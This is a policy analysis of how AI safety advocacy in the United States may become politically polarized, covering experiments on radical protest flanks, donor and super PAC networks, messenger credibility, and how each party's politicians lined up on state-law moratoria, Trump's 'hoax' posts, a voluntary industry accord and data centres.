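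*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on 2,772 people that avoided that problem. In the climate experiment, some participants read about a group that held peaceful marches, and others read about a group that damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support for the moderates averaged 73.2 out of 100 after the violent version and 69.3 after the peaceful one, and willingness to act for them averaged 53.1 and 48.9. The first group's demands also varied, from a 15-year phase-out of fossil fuels in cars and heating to an end to all fossil fuels within a year, but this made no clear difference to support for the moderates. Democrats and Republicans reacted alike.

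The French experiment tested for the same benefit and didn't find it. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from studies that used invented newspaper articles. A radical group raised support for moderates in a British study of 485 people, but in an American study of 455 people it mainly lowered support for the radicals. People who already sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

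In everyday politics, people learn about protests from newspapers and politicians who have their own views of the protesters. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, studied 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets. They used a language model to judge attitudes to Fridays for Future, a group known for authorized marches, and checked the model's judgments against those of human readers. They then compared the effects on these attitudes of recent coverage of that group and of Last Generation, which blocked roads.

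| Change in the odds of a more favourable comment on Fridays for Future | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more articles in 30 days about Last Generation | +7% | −5% |
| Ten more articles in 30 days about Fridays for Future | −10% | +4% |

Coverage of the radicals therefore helped the moderates among left-leaning commenters and hurt them among right-leaning ones. This is the most direct evidence that a radical flank can push political camps apart. The gains on the left didn't last, and over longer periods heavy coverage of Last Generation slowed the growth of support there. People who comment on news articles are unusually engaged, so the effect on ordinary voters may be smaller. Other events could also have influenced both the coverage and the comments.

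Moderates do best when the public sees them as separate from the radicals and already has some sympathy for the cause. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convince people that the two groups are the same. Leicht thinks this would be easy in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both protesters and policy experts. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, ran into this problem when it hired Sherman to run its public engagement. Within weeks, clips spread of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". The center parted ways with him, and he said he regretted his words.

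The experiments also suggest that a peaceful march for a ban on superintelligence would do little harm to groups that ask only for audits, because the effects came mostly from radical tactics rather than radical demands. The demand could still put off Republicans who dislike regulation, however polite the marchers were, because they would be objecting to the ban itself.

### Four ways to organize

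Advocates have proposed or tried several designs, and each deals with a different part of the danger.

| Design | What it mainly prevents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow groups, each for one constituency | Takeover by other causes, and blame for radicals | A large following concerned with loss of control |
| Strict discipline on a single issue | Hostility caused by unrelated causes | Allies who expect help in return |
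| Separate organizations for left and right | Distrust of the other side's messengers | A common membership and a single voice |
| A broad alliance on jobs and corporate power | Neglect by politicians, and capture by one party if both sides stay | Control over the demands |

Leicht prefers narrow groups like Encode, a youth organization that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. He suggests similar groups for workers or for artists worried about copyright. Such groups have a stable purpose, and a scandal elsewhere in AI safety would hardly affect them. But his complaint about vague mandates applies here too, because a law against abusive images doesn't make a developer test whether its model can escape human control. Narrow groups can also lean toward one party, as American unions do, so their backers would have to choose constituencies on both sides.

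PauseAI US is, in a sense, a single-issue group. Felix de Simone told Transformer that it welcomes people with any reason for concern, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This makes it harder for other interests to take over the group's demand, but also harder for the group to revise it. Humans in Control (2026) calls itself a cross-partisan grassroots organization and wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 election. It seeks a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control, which is a less specific demand. That leaves room for new policies as the technology changes, but a legislator can't vote on it until someone turns it into a bill. Even if the leaders of either group stay silent on immigration, they can't stop their supporters from speaking about it.

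Humans First has tried two of the designs. The Center for AI Safety helped set it up and lent it money, and it launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan group with a left and a right coalition. A month later it became a conservative organization under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organize the pro-Trump rally in Washington on January 6, 2021. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). The left coalition began to form its own organization.

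In May more than 60 Trump supporters signed the conservative group's letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, which AI safety advocates also want. People tend to find arguments from their own side more persuasive, as the vaccine experiment found, and a joint organization might have struggled to collect those signatures. But accusations of astroturfing continued after the change of form. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called the group a disguised project of the left, and The Daily Wire's *Fake MAGA Anti-AI Group’s Conservative Branding Crumbles* attacked its use of a left-wing network to set up protests. Humans First has also shifted its focus towards data centres, the kind of drift Leicht predicted. Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives wrote to a local organizer about their unease with the group's conservative ties.

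A broad alliance tries to keep such people together. In March 2026 Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups backed a declaration of 34 principles on AI. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists them under themes such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. Unions and churches have members of their own, so opponents would find it harder to dismiss their support as bought. However, agreement on principles may fade when someone writes a bill. Allies also bring other causes. Spitfire News, writing from the left, criticizes Humans First for praising Blackburn, whom it accuses of backing a children's online safety bill to limit what children can read about being transgender.

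The opponents of the state-law moratorium avoided most of these problems. They had to win only one vote and didn't need to agree on a programme, and Bannon's supporters didn't have to join any group that included Democrats. PauseAI took part, but Leicht thinks it contributed too little compared with Bannon for anyone to call the opposition manufactured. Such an alliance is easier to form against a bill than for one, because people who want different AI laws can all oppose a ban on state AI laws.

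## Donors and messengers as party signals

Few voters study AI bills, so many judge them by who funds and speaks for them. One news story about a donor can make a cause look partisan, self-interested or both. The opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws looked spontaneous partly because nobody could trace it to a wealthy donor.

### When voters hear about the money

Robison tested how much stories about lobbyists and donors weaken a party's influence on its supporters. In November 2018 he asked 1,013 Democrats and Republicans about a plan to hand air traffic control to a private non-profit. In early 2019 he ran two more experiments, with 1,582 and 2,460 partisans, on changes to state taxes. Some participants read only the arguments for and against the plan. Others also learned that their party supported it and the other party opposed it. The rest learned the parties' positions and then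 read a short passage in which critics said lobbyists or donors had influenced their party.

Across the three experiments, the party's endorsement raised support for the plan by about 8 points, but by only about 4 among people who also read about lobbyists or donors.

Friendly donors did little to reassure people. In the largest experiment, participants read that their party had endorsed a plan because of money from companies, labour unions or unnamed interest groups. Reading about company money reduced the endorsement's effect on Republicans by 12 points, although Republicans trust companies more than Democrats do. Union money reduced its effect on Democrats by 5 points. Participants who read about the money still expected the plan to do about as much good as other participants did, so many of them seem to have objected to how their party had reached its decision.

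Robison repeated the tax experiment with about 1,000 people in September 2020 and found that the donor story did not clearly reduce the endorsement's effect. The endorsement raised support by 12 points on its own and by 10 with the donor story. He suggests that people may have defended their party more strongly because a presidential campaign was at its height. When he combined all four experiments, the donor story still halved the endorsement's effect.

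Publicity about political funding could therefore slow polarization over AI. Republicans who hear that AI investors funded their leaders may be less willing to follow them in opposing safety rules, and Democrats may react the same way if they hear that an AI company funded groups backing their leaders. But the 2020 result suggests that publicity might not have this effect in a presidential election year, when leaders' signals are most prominent. Robison also studied only parties, so he didn't test how Republicans react when they learn that a nonpartisan group has Democratic donors, which is the case AI safety advocates have most reason to worry about.

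### Politicians, experts and popes

As in the vaccine experiment, the source of a correction mattered in Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs's *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018). They attributed corrections about the scientific consensus to Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan scientists, and the corrections attributed to Republicans were the most persuasive. A Republican who accepts climate science appears to be speaking against his party's interest, so listeners have less reason to distrust him. A Republican who warns about AI may gain the same advantage, but only if people think his party leans against such warnings.

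Expert credentials may matter less than advocates hope. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that a human policy expert had written the message, told others that an expert AI model had, and didn't name an author to the rest. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. But most participants had no partisan reason to care who wrote the message, so the result doesn't show how they would treat an expert they associate with the other side.

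Party loyalty can also outweigh religious authority. Pope Francis called for urgent action on climate change in 2015. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after, and reported in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016) that people who had heard of his appeal were more divided by ideology than those who hadn't. Conservative Catholics tended to rate the pope as less credible on the subject instead of changing their views on climate change. The appeal may not have caused the division, because people who already held strong opinions may have been more likely to hear about it. The parties had also been far apart on climate for years by 2015, and a pope who speaks before the parties divide on an issue might have more influence.

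Toscano and Stone's survey can't settle this for AI, because it left out Pope Leo XIV's name, and other research on AI risk has focused on the message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages moment by moment. The most successful sequence, which worked with men and women of both ideologies, began with present harms such as lost jobs, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophe. But focus groups are small, and these tests don't show whether the same words would have worked as well from a Democratic senator.

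An experiment could find out by giving everyone the same warning about loss of control and randomly naming its author as a Republican senator, a Democratic senator, a pastor, a computer scientist, an AI company's chief executive or nobody. It would need a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two messengers, when about half of people agree with the warning, researchers need roughly

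*2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people for each messenger.*

A survey with six versions would need about 9,400 Republicans and as many Democrats. A survey of 1,000 people split between the parties could miss even a fairly large messenger effect.

### Who pays for AI safety

A few people who made fortunes in technology have supplied much of the money for AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants over the past decade, and it counts Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, among the most influential. Both have supported effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Moskovitz gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

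Moskovitz's political giving has favoured Democrats. In a 2016 essay, *Compelled to Act*, he announced that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, would spend $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump and elect Democrats. They gave roughly $50 million more in the 2020 elections, nearly all to Democratic causes. Tallinn is Estonian, and American law bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from giving to candidates. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who funded effective altruist causes before his conviction for fraud, gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections. Public records showed most of it going to Democrats, though he later said he had secretly given Republicans about as much.

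A Republican who looked up these donors could reasonably conclude that they favor Democrats. That doesn't make their AI grants partisan, since American charities aren't allowed to support candidates, but opponents could truthfully point to the donors' sympathies.

The best-known critic is David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He blames what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. In October 2025 he also accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would favour it and damage start-ups. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so they could profit if rules hurt its competitors. Super PACs backed by Meta and by OpenAI's allies make a similar charge. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told a reporter that Alex Bores was acting as a tool of effective altruism (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's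 AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Bores, a Democratic state legislator, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. He replied that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

Anthropic (2026) says that effective rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates' warnings weren't meant to help AI companies. But he thought many advocates were too cozy with those companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

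The financial links are real, but they don't explain everything AI safety groups want. Worries about AI risk predate Anthropic, founded in 2021, and a ban on superintelligence would prevent Anthropic from building its most ambitious products. The charge is more plausible for moderate rules that a large company can afford and a smaller rival can't. Exempting small developers weakens the charge, but a start-up hoping to catch the leaders would eventually face the same costs.

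Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI & Digital Policy promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the newspaper that money on both sides had polarized the field. She said officials now see AI safety as something to either embrace or push back against, as the Trump administration does. Her account is based on her experience of policymakers, and nobody has tested whether they would have behaved differently without the money.

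### Two networks with two arms each

Both main super PAC networks have bipartisan leadership and a separate committee for each party. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) lists Leading the Future's donors up to 29 October, based on official filings. HR NEWS (2026) describes how the networks are organized, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending totals.

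| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide | Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, both former members of Congress |
| Main aim | One national framework for AI that protects innovation | Stronger safeguards, and no block on state laws unless Congress passes better ones |
| Main known donors | $100 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm; $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | $40 million from Anthropic, which may not go towards elections; $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
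| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |

The table makes the networks look further apart on policy than they are. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. Leading the Future supported the weakened final version of New York's RAISE Act, though it opposed Bores for having sought a stricter one. Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could replace state laws. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Leading the Future says it wants to keep China from overtaking the United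 States in AI and to bring AI's benefits to the public.

Each network is also linked to an AI company's interests. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival. Neither company runs a network, and both stress their independence. In July Anthropic (2026) said that neither of its two $20 million gifts could be used to influence a candidate's election. The restriction has some effect, but a gift that pays for a group's public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Carson told CNBC that its donors included employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies.

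### Whether giving to both parties changes the signal

Most voters who saw the networks' advertisements would have learned nothing about AI from them. Leading the Future borrowed the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of talking about subjects that move voters, such as the economy and immigration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) reports that industry groups' advertisements in Democratic races often promised that a candidate would stand up to Trump, while the AI super PACs told Republicans about his endorsements. Public First's network used similar methods. An advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican it supported, quoted Trump's praise for her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'*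 (2026).

This hides the signal only until an opponent talks about the money. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026) describes how a group supporting Democratic Senate campaigns told South Carolina voters that "data centers are bankrolling" the Republican senator Darline Graham. In Manhattan, Leading the Future ran advertisements reminding Democrats that Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022.

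For people who do know about the donors, giving to both parties can make a group look less partisan. How much it helps depends on why they think the group does it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Republican legislator starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that a new AI safety group works for the Democrats. She then learns that its main donor usually supports Democrats. If 80 per cent of Democratic fronts have such a donor, and 20 per cent of independent groups do, her suspicion should rise to 63 per cent:

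*(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63*

Next she learns that the group has a Republican arm. If independent groups are twice as likely as fronts to have one, her suspicion falls to 46 per cent, which is still higher than where it started. If she thinks a clever front would be just as likely to set one up, her suspicion stays at 63 per cent.

The donor networks' spending can be read as either bipartisan or partisan. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future gave its Democratic and Republican arms $10 million each in the second quarter of 2026. In Texas, however, the group had backed only Republicans by mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reports that Public First backed Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, for governor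 of Tennessee. But Public First's most expensive known campaign was for Bores, a Democrat.

According to Newsweek figures reported by Financial Express, pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats, while groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. These totals cover more than the two networks, and a group can attack a party's incumbents to change who holds their seats, without opposing the party itself. Still, a Republican politician could conclude from the totals that industry was friendlier to her party than safety advocates were.

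Donors' other gifts support the same conclusion, though less clearly than some accounts suggest. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the Brockmans gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. The Nation reports that they gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, and $25 million to Leading the Future, which would account for the full $50 million. Only the gift to MAGA Inc. was plainly Republican. In October, Ron Conway, whom NDTV Profit describes as Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate to it again. Innovation Council Action, a Republican-focused group aligned with the White House, pledged $100 million, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026).

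The timing of the spending limited how much it could divide the parties. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported by HR NEWS, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. A Manhattan Democrat who followed the Bores race saw AI money on both sides of a contest between Democrats. The spending may have made AI regulation more important to her, but it gave her little reason to think Republicans opposed regulation.

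Giving through separate Republican and Democratic arms hides donors' party leanings from casual voters and partly balances them for politicians, but it does less to reassure anyone who checks where the donors' other money goes. Secret gifts can't offset those leanings in public. Even if Bankman-Fried gave Republicans as much as he claimed, he was publicly known as a Democratic donor while he was giving.

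### OpenAI, Anthropic and the company ratings

A company's reputation can show whether people are coming to associate the AI industry with a party. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) covers 100 of the most visible companies in America. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but that the difference was 12 points by 2026. Anthropic's partisan gap in 2026 was 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th.

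OpenAI's president gave heavily to Trump's super PAC between the two surveys, which fits the idea that donors' politics affect a brand. But partisan gaps also widened for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X. An industry-wide cause, such as the change of US president or technology executives' closer relations with Trump, could explain much of OpenAI's change.

Anthropic had meanwhile angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute might explain its small partisan gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Republicans' growing warmth towards AI companies would have made Anthropic 10 points more popular with Republicans than with Democrats. If the dispute raised its standing among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, reducing the gap by 9 points, only 1 point would remain. Anthropic would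 then look neutral because two party signals had cancelled out, and the gap could widen if either one faded.

A simpler explanation may be that many people have never heard of the dispute, or that they judge Anthropic by its products. Small gaps are also common among well-regarded companies, with the ten highest-rated averaging 2.3 points. The poll doesn't include Anthropic's scores from before the dispute or separate scores for people who knew about it, so it can't show which explanation is right. The poll also came out in May 2026, a month before the administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful model.

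The ratings are even weaker evidence of how people view AI safety as a cause. A Republican who admires OpenAI can still want the government to test its models, and a Democrat can trust Anthropic without seeing a need for new rules. But if people come to see AI safety as Anthropic's cause, the company's next dispute with a president could affect how they view safety rules it had no part in writing.

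### Paid creators and conservative voices

AI safety groups have started paying people whose audiences don't already follow the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. A ControlAI-sponsored episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow drew another 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

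View counts don't show who watched or whether anyone changed their mind. The published figures also don't divide viewers by party, so they can't show whether these videos reach Republicans. The Berkeley fellowship for creators included former climate activists, whose earlier work might suggest a political side to viewers who know it. It also included Janet Oganah, who makes videos about AI and work. Her audience is about 70 per cent women and includes many people from the African diaspora. She may reach people the field has neglected without reaching more conservatives.

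Some viewers might discount a paid creator, just as Robison's participants discounted their own party when they learned about money behind its position. A creator who keeps some independence may be more believable, but may not deliver the sponsor's message. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing view seriously.

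The industry also chooses its messengers. Build American AI spent more than $5 million on television advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. One in Ohio talked about electricians, engineers and manufacturers, and credited data centres with 95,000 jobs in the state. Workers may be as useful to Leading the Future as pastors are to AI safety groups, because neither looks like a technology investor.

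Conservative and religious spokespeople are a better test of whether AI safety can widen its support, since they bring audiences who might distrust a Democratic donor. The Future of Life Institute counts the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader among the endorsers of the March 2026 declaration on AI. But the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Michael Toscano, of the Institute for Family Studies, told Weigel that Trump needed to hear from religious Americans, workers, and the pro-family and child-safety movement, all of whom had their own policy ideas about AI. A pastor worried about chatbots' effects on children may persuade his congregation that AI needs rules, but its members may ask only for rules on chatbots.

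## How politicians in each party have lined up on AI

Between May 2025 and December 2026, politicians within each party disagreed about AI. President Trump called warnings about it a hoax, while the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked for a national halt to new data centres. Some Democrats proposed a similar halt, while other Democratic officials had competed to attract data centres. Positions also varied by subject, and a politician who wants to protect children from chatbots may have no view on the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

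### The state-law moratorium

In spring 2025 House Republicans added the moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package. They wanted to spare companies a different set of rules in each state, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act*. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 in May, but members had to vote on the whole package, so the result is poor evidence of their views on AI. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium.

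The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

In the Senate, Republicans used a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes measures unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants for broadband. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes an early version that covered $500 million in new grants. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a later version put $42 billion at stake. Under either version, a senator could oppose the moratorium to protect rural internet connections.

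Opponents of the moratorium included unions, left-wing Democrats, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote that they supported Trump's vision of American AI dominance but not a limit on states' power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed.

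Cruz tried to save the moratorium by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and add exemptions. Bannon and others complained to her office, and she abandoned the deal. She said the new wording could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025. The bill became law without the moratorium three days later.

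The margin exaggerates how far senators agreed. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that he had suggested an unrecorded voice vote before Blackburn asked for a recorded one. With all 47 members of the Democratic side opposed to the moratorium, the amendment needed only four Republican votes to pass. Woolf names Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, and Blackburn was the fourth. The other 48 Republicans who voted for the amendment may have disliked the moratorium, or they may have seen no reason to go on record supporting a provision that was going to be removed anyway.

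The vote is also weak evidence of senators' views on severe harm from AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Blackburn was willing to let Congress override state laws once it had passed protections for children and privacy. Still, the vote left California and New York free to pass laws on the most advanced models later that year.

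A second attempt tested Republicans more directly, because Trump openly led it. In November 2025 he urged Congress to override state AI laws, if necessary through a defence bill. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, compared the idea to Covid mask mandates, and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said the country had already let social media companies harm children, according to the Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*. Congress again refused. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

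### Trump's "hoax" posts and the accord

Trump has changed his tone on catastrophic risk more than his position. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development, citing the Hugging Face break-in. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

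Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six social media posts. He wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He asked why business leaders would request regulation that could bankrupt them, and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

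Trump also tied the warnings to Democrats, accusing them of spreading fear and comparing the warnings to climate change, the investigation of his campaign's links to Russia and his two impeachments. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, calls this language the "partisan grammar" of Trump's movement. Supporters know what Trump means by a hoax and whom he usually blames for one, even if they know nothing about AI audits.

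Trump was responding mainly to company executives, so a president can pull AI safety into party conflict even without a mass movement. But he described fear of AI and opposition to data centres as parts of the same conspiracy. His supporters could therefore associate safety advocates with the campaign against data centres even if those advocates avoid it.

Later that day, Trump repeated the word "hoax" by phone to a technology conference in Los Angeles, but added that "we have to be a little bit careful", CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, offered a milder interpretation, which a Republican could accept and still want safety tests. He said Trump was rejecting the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

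Two weeks after the posts, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four kinds of control:

- monitoring its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of its board to oversee the rest

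Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". Its text allows that, as the technology develops, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

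The posts can be reconciled with the accord. Trump thinks predictions of extinction are false and that binding rules would waste America's lead over China, but he accepts that companies should check their own models. His administration has also continued to work on AI's risks. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, which must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that in November Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks and energy companies to report attacks by AI systems, including autonomous agents. Advocates of outside audits can therefore cite a document Trump signed, while advocates of a pause face his opposition.

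Other Republicans have taken the danger more seriously in public. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and asked at a hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue". Bannon and Bernie Sanders planned a joint event on human control of AI for the day after Trump's posts, according to Salon's *Hoax* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require that people be able to turn off any AI model, has supporters in both parties. Vice President JD Vance, however, has sided with Trump against tighter controls.

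Democrats differ mainly over how much to restrict AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to ban superintelligence, and Sanders speaks of a threat to humanity's future. Cantwell has proposed standards and audits that would let development continue. Democratic voters hear several remedies from their politicians, but less disagreement than Republican voters hear from theirs about whether the danger is real.

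### Jobs and children

On jobs, Republicans are split mainly between the administration and the populists. When Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, Bannon predicted mass unemployment among people under 30. The White House argues that AI will make workers more productive, and Vance has promised them higher wages.

Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, predicted that job losses from AI would be a top issue in the 2028 campaign. He then argued that the victims would be mostly college-educated Democrats, while people who work with their hands would probably keep their jobs. If that view spread, Republicans could come to see job losses, which now worry voters in both parties, as a problem for Democrats.

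Democrats agree more about the threat to jobs than about the remedy. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed taxing AI companies' profits to retrain workers. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez focus more on the wealth and power that AI gives to technology companies. The New Democrats, a group of moderate House Democrats who generally favour business and innovation, have a working group on AI. Its vice chair, Sara Jacobs, said in 2025 that neither party's coalition had a uniform position on technology.

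The parties agree most about children's safety. A Republican governor and a Democratic senator can make almost the same case for protecting children, and neither has to mention loss of control of AI. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act against sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, with wide support in both parties and an endorsement from Melania Trump. Republicans mainly disagree among themselves about who should write further rules. Cox and Paxton want to keep the states' power to act, while Cruz has tried to limit it.

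### Data centres and Hawley's moratorium

Trump has consistently supported data centres. On 6 November 2026, three days after his party lost both chambers of Congress, he said only "foolish" leaders would refuse AI infrastructure, according to Raw Story's *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade* (2026). Later that month he threatened a heavy tax on American companies that build data centres abroad. He advised communities to bargain for lower bills, money for teachers or direct payments, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

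Many Republicans had already moved away from Trump. Bobic (2026) reports in *Trump's Call to 'Let Data Reign' Clashes with Republicans' Caution* that, before the elections, candidates were promising to pause new data centres. Lacalle (2026) reports in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* that the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more in August and halted environmental permits in September. Lacalle opposes such measures because he thinks delays in America would let China catch up.

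Democrats changed position too. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, welcomed a $20 billion Amazon investment in data centres in 2025. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a national data centre moratorium in March 2026, few colleagues joined them. In *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) found that it still had little support in July. By November, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy and commerce committee, had also called for a national moratorium.

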